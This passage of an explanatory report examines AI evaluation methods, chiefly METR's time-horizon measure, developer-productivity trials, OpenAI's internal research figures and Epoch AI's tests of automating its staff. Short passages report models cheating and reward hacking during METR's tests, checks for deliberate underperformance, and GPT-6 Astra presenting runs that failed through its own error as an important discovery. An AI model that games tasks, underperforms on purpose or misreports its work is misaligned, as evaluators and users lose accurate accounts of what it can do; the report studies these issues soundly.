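Even without company sponsorship, benchmark authors benefit when leading companies adopt their test, because they gain a citation whenever another paper reports a score on it. Question writers may also earn money. A commenter on the LessWrong post found job advertisements in which Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in writers' fees. The fees give mathematicians a reason to write good problems, but no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, especially as many didn't know it was involved.

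Benchmark authors also have an incentive to make large claims, because a test of general intelligence attracts more attention than a test of algebra. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that such claims help AI companies present their models as human-like. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition. Almost half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were intended to measure.

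Branford and Kraft overstate parts of their case. They quote the Humanity's Last Exam paper by Phan and colleagues as an example of overselling, but leave out its caveat that a high score wouldn't by itself show that a model can do independent research. They also write that the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which is hard to accept given the results on the withheld problems and the scores of Anthropic's models.

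A mathematics score gives some information about a model's general ability, but it can mislead someone choosing a model for a particular job, such as programming. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest mathematics rating so far, 170, but rated Claude Fable 5.1 higher in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

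## METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of tasks

Few people can tell from a mathematics score how much of a person's work a model could do. METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review AI-written code, tries to measure this in hours of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR first published its chart of horizons against release dates in March 2025. People with very different aims now rely on it, and a steep line helps all of them make their case. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who use the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, safety campaigners who treat it as a warning, and executives who have changed their companies' strategies because of it.

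### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial program run much faster takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

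METR hired skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths.

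Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as pass or fail. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly human performance. Models failed more often on longer tasks, and the logarithm of a task's length accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the average success rate.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

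P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t. Chatbot Arena uses the same kind of curve for its ratings, with an opposing model in place of the task. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. A program searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and failures.

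### A two-hour horizon worked through

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.88. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about 25 minutes. Dividing 25 by 120 gives 0.208, and raising that to the power 0.88 gives 0.25, so the chance of success is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 was close to this example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, reports that METR first put the model's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%.

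Someone who needs near-perfect reliability might care more about the 40 seconds at the top of the table than about the two hours. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred had a faulty test, even a perfect model could score only 99%.

The 80% figure also needs some caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the method's limitations. If a model starts to solve more of the very long tasks, the best-fitting curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

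*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to estimate how long models take to become reliable at tasks of a given length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes respectively, a ratio of about four, or two doublings. If horizons double every seven months, models should reach an 80% success rate in 14 months on tasks they now complete half the time. If they double every 3.6 months, it should take about seven months. Both estimates assume that the ratio between the horizons stays the same.

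A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a horizon does not mean

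A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not, as many readers assume, to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing tasks together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

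A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of an employee's job. The people METR timed were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates were consistent with task lengths based on the contractors' times. At those ratios, two hours of a newcomer's work would take an experienced maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

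METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a horizon measured in software can't be applied to law or nursing. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. For these reasons, METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues measured horizons that rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

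They also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 failures, an early GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too soon in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because o1 solved more tasks and the ones it failed were harder.

Yearly growth is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year, which is twelve months divided by the doubling time. A seven-month doubling time means about 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3.

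| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the apparent acceleration in the table came from new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which means 4.6-fold growth a year, compared with 6.9-fold on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to more than three and a half hours, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, the same problem as in Vaintrob's example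 of two benchmarks with different shares of short and long tasks. The new doubling time was still within the old one's margin of error.

The revised suite had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The shortage of long tasks became obvious when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

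In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less (METR, 2026). In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kwa and colleagues had proposed the time horizon fourteen months earlier, partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate so quickly, but by May their own task suite was close to saturation too.

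METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three eight-hour working days. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

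A simple check gives a similar rate. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and going from one hour to 27 takes 4.8 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. This rate is approximate because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

### Tasks that call for judgement

The November update also included tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

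Training methods are a likely reason for the models' weakness on open-ended work. Reinforcement learning needs a result to reward, and a program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but nobody can check that quickly whether a research question was worth asking. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who helped expose GPT-4's contamination on Codeforces, welcomed the new tasks and said the weakness didn't surprise him.

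The zero for evaluation design doesn't show how close the best attempts came or whether they were better than earlier models' attempts. The judges design evaluations for a living, so they were well qualified but had a stake in the result. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks in general. These results mean that the 27-hour horizon can't represent AI research as a whole, since choosing what to test is a large part of that work.

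### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the University of California, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a curve that could bend to fit the data.

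The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than tasks of a few minutes. So although minutes are a natural unit of time, as Vaintrob hoped, they don't measure difficulty evenly. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

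To test whether the added complexity of their version improved its predictions, Nguyen and Fithian split METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups. They fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their predictions beat those from a slightly improved version of METR's formula on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agreed on the strongest models, so the flat stretch changes the chart's earlier figures more than its latest ones.

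Nguyen and Fithian also found that models tended to get the same result each time they attempted a task. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the model either passed every time or failed every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore gives METR less information than independent attempts would, so a precise horizon depends on having more tasks rather than more attempts.

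Another of their results partly supports METR's chart. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, then rescaled the estimates to fit the chart. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore track ability well even where their lengths in minutes are wrong.

The study doesn't dispute that growth has been exponential. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the formula can't have created the trend. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the data, which run to roughly 30 hours. They also assume that the tasks are representative and that METR measured the human times well.

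### How long people really take

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, allows for this uncertainty and finds that the confidence intervals for the horizons become 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a stated horizon of 27 hours could be 12 hours or 62.

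METR also leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 succeeded. If two people finish a task in two and eight hours and a third gives up after ten, METR records a length of four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, though a typical person would probably need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method may understate models' abilities.

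The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If one model's horizon is one hour and a later model's is two, multiplying both by 2.3 still leaves one doubling between them. Kwa and colleagues had said they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model, for a similar reason.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than METR reports. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this.

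SWE-bench Verified shows how such an error might work. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to that benchmark, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks with 2024 models. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long the tasks would take engineers who already knew the code, and the researchers suspected they were especially low for easy tasks. That would make early models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast. Contamination that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may also have helped the newer models.

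*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a related objection to the fixed 50% mark. People fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model that succeeds at half of the very long tasks might already be as reliable as a person. The paper proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length, which makes recent progress look faster. But METR has given little weight to its human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Someone paid to try a 20-hour task may give up when an employee would have to carry on, so the measured human rates are probably too low for a fair comparison.

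Even a reliable estimate of the past doubling time leaves the future one uncertain. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. However, Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable curves fitted the January 2026 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. This uncertainty matters most for forecasts that extend the trend by years, such as AI 2027.

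### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's most persistent critics object to its tasks. Each task has clear instructions, needs no background knowledge of a project, and ends with a result that a program can score. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin uses METR's own data to argue that such tasks make the models look more capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made that result its headline, and that the chart would then have had much less influence.

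METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. Its main defence is that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. If a model's horizon on messy work were an eighth of its horizon on tidy work, messy work would be three doublings behind, or a year at four months per doubling. The factor of eight matters to someone deciding whether to use a model today, but it makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, provided both kinds of work keep improving at the same rate.

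METR also points to a follow-up study that found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin replies that the study's benchmarks share the faults of METR's own: many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Witkin raises a good point about whether these benchmarks are independent evidence. If companies put most effort into skills that a program can check, every benchmark of such skills will show fast growth, and agreement among them won't show whether AI is improving as fast at other work.

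In some fields, the time a task takes a person may not be a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time a person needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports much shorter horizons for real work inside AI companies than extensions of METR's trend would suggest.

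The objection is therefore strong against reading 27 hours as the length of job a manager could hand over to a model. The evidence is mixed on whether it also undermines the doubling time. Models improved at a similar pace on METR's messier and tidier tasks, but Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon on real internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend would predict. The November tasks on judgement could help settle this if METR repeats them with later models.

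### What METR publishes and what it needs from developers

Chatbot Arena lets a company see its score privately and withdraw. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. Developers therefore don't choose whether an estimate is published, but METR still decides which models to test and when an estimate is good enough. In August 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page among recent models without a horizon, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. METR attributes the gaps to limited staff time. It draws the trend only through models that were the best at their release, so omitting weaker models makes little difference, but omitting a leading one could change the slope.

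A test usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small practice set and picks the harness that suits it, then makes six attempts at each task in a separate set. The harness affected horizons less than it affected scores on ARC-AGI-3. When METR switched to software from the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same tasks fell from 289 minutes to 270. But OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did significantly worse with the new software, so the effect differed between companies' models.

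METR then looks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review them before METR sets the final scores. In January it also rewrote or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. These checks matter most for the longest horizons, where a few false passes on long tasks could add hours to the estimate. The checks can also make a horizon too short. If METR fails a run because the model took a shortcut, the model gets no credit for a task it might have solved without one.

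METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies use them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing from them. Not taking payment keeps it an independent evaluator, but a company it offended could still make its work slower and more expensive.

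This dependence would give METR a reason to go easy on developers. Its concern about AI risks gives it a reason to report fast progress, as does the attention that a steep trend brings to a small non-profit. There is little sign that these incentives have changed the trend. METR publishes its analysis code and most of the results behind the chart, and two outside reanalyses still found exponential growth. Its March correction lowered its most striking figures, and it published the failures on judgement tasks alongside the 27-hour horizon.

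Outsiders can check much less of METR's work when it depends on confidential information. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), part of METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

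## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

In the spring of 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and almost every new release could finish longer tasks than the last. METR also tested how much AI helped programmers with their own work that spring, and found that experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use it.

### The slowdown of 2025

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on established open-source projects. It paid them $150 an hour to do 246 tasks they chose, such as fixing bugs and adding features. After the developers described each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. This stopped them from saving AI for the tasks that suited it best, so a consistent difference in time between the two groups of tasks would reflect the effect of AI.

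The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to take 46 minutes and later thought they had taken 48, but they actually took about 71.

The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because many claims about AI at work rely on people's estimates of how much time they save. METR gained little from finding a slowdown, which fit poorly with its own chart showing a steep rise in time horizons.

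### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
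| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some people online reported METR's findings as an 18% productivity boost, but *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that METR did not claim this. The 18% comes from ten people, and the intervals for both groups include a slowdown.

The trial broke down because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

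Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from METR's trial, METR measures a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

METR made the problem worse by cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. It also had trouble measuring time, since developers often did something else while an AI agent worked. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

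METR thinks these faults probably hid part of the benefit, making the true speed-up larger than the one it measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately used assumptions that favour large speed-ups and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. This figure gives a rough idea of how much the withheld work might matter, but its author doesn't offer it as a best guess. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration", a stronger claim than these intervals alone can support.

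METR could return to giving everyone the same fixed tasks, but the study would be less realistic because developers would not be doing their normal work. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to join.

Surveys don't need a group working without AI, but they bring back the problem of people misjudging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would mean a 67% cut in time, far more than either trial group showed. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

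### OpenAI's figures on its own research

An AI company can look at records of real work instead of running a trial. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

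OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out on 18 November. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent that fails at about two-thirds of these longer tasks is some way from doing several days' work unaided. The definition of an intern allows for human direction, so these results are consistent with the September announcement, but its readers could easily have expected more.

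The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when researchers asked them to watch training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when asked to write the code that runs finished models for users.

In the September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need. Nobody timed people doing these tasks, whereas METR does time people for its time horizons. If the estimates were double the true times, the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would take people one to two hours. To judge whether each task had succeeded, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories.

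OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The November report updated its method for comparing March with October, so its rates don't directly continue the September series.

A larger difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and a change in those choices can change the overall success rate even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to half, the rate rises to 52%.

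The bias could also run the other way, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder problems, which would hide part of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight estimated human hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI warned that the figures can't isolate a gain in ability because the mix of tasks is changing. It could measure that gain better by running its latest agents on a fixed sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

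High success rates help OpenAI show investors and recruits that it is on track to reach its next goal, building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Low rates would reassure people who fear that AI will soon improve itself without human control, and would weaken the case for strict rules. OpenAI also wants governments to require every leading developer to track such progress publicly, which would be easier for a company that already does so.

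There is no clear sign that these interests changed the November figures. OpenAI published the weak results for coding alongside the strong ones, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the study complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor judgement. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the classifier's output, so they can't verify the rates.

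The report's survey deserves less weight than its success rates. In a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That answer shows how much researchers value the agents, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI chose the tasks itself and had people grade the results. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that it would be happy to let the model do the task. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks in the October round, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell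 and Stewart, 2026).

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it put so much information into one chart that the chart failed to make its point.

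These failures show why a model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. If a rubric has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95%, it meets all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but models can still suddenly become more useful to employers after years of steady improvement in average scores.

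Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch AI's capability index are nearly equal. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

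The models' failure on every task is less damning than it seems, because Hong and colleagues had dropped chart-making from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, models will always fail the ones that remain. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar filter.

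Models that tie on the index can still differ greatly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, overall ratings of 166 and 164, but GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI's staff need good charts and research plans more than proofs, so an average that includes a lot of mathematics may not predict which model would serve them better.

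Other employers might get a different ranking. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark, GDPx, from 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it reports that the model is poor at software engineering. The 17-point gap is therefore good evidence about work like Epoch AI's, but weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

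Epoch AI's employees were testing whether AI could replace them, which gave them a reason to grade strictly. But the organisation also publishes the index, which looks less useful if two models that nearly tie on it perform very differently in the employees' tests. The employees also reported AI's success with basic charts.

### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

Ramez Naam used internal company figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into the horizons they would be expected to have on METR's tasks, then compared these with horizons he derived from the companies' data, all at 80% success. For matched models, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

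The gap was even wider for the best model available on 1 September. Its projected horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes.

Much of that larger multiple comes from the projection being too long. METR's 27 hours for the best public models is a 50% horizon, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 was about four to five and a half times the 80% horizon. If the same holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon on METR's tasks would be about five to seven hours, and the projection would be roughly four or five times too long even as a forecast of METR's own results. Five to seven hours is still about 25 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a large gap remains unexplained.

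METR's formula allows a rough check on the internal results. If we assume that every task in one of OpenAI's two groups took 2.8 hours and every task in the other took 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, we can find the curve that passes through both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
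| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure, but his choice of the 80% mark makes the gap look much larger than it does at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the internal horizon of 2.2 hours. The choice also affects how fast progress appears to be. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they depend on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

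The two kinds of horizon may also count human time differently. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the project. If that ratio applied at OpenAI, 12 minutes of an insider's time would equal 1 to 3.6 hours of a newcomer's, which could remove most of the gap. To settle this, OpenAI would have to say whose time it estimates.

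Success on a benchmark also means something different from success in real work. A METR task is known to be possible, and a program scores the result. Outside the benchmark, a researcher may give an agent an idea that can't work, or forget to give it access to a file. If the researcher steps in to change the plan, the agent hasn't finished without help, even if it was doing well.

Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. They matter most when the required success rate is high. The model in METR's example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, it can do that only for tasks of up to about five minutes, so its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its original length even though its ability hasn't changed. If more than 20% of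 the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

The best reply to Naam is therefore that most of the 33-fold difference comes from comparing two different quantities. Timing tasks by how long insiders take and including a modest share of impossible tasks could each shorten the internal horizon about fivefold, or about 25-fold together. Neither explanation is proven, but both are plausible.

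This reply works less well against Naam's claim about growth. If the share of impossible tasks stays constant, it shortens every horizon by the same proportion and doesn't change the doubling time. The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon would then need another explanation, such as researchers giving their agents harder work, or reliability improving more slowly in real research than on benchmarks. The published figures aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

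Naam is also right about how people use the charts. Someone who wants to know when AI could run a research project needs to know how well it handles vague instructions, missing files and bad ideas, which are common in research. For that purpose, OpenAI's 46% is more informative than a 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks, even though METR measured the horizon more carefully.

Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail about its internal work than OpenAI. One objection he lists is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and his comparison can't rule that out.

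## METR's assessment of the speed of progress at Anthropic

Naam had little internal data from Anthropic, but METR had much more. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, and in November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main evidence they could publish comes from a capability index that Epoch AI designed and Anthropic adapted for its own use.

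### How one index links old tests to new ones

The best models saturate most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts many tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for single questions in a related mathematics index. In the main index, a and b describe a whole benchmark, and the formula gives a model's expected score on it.

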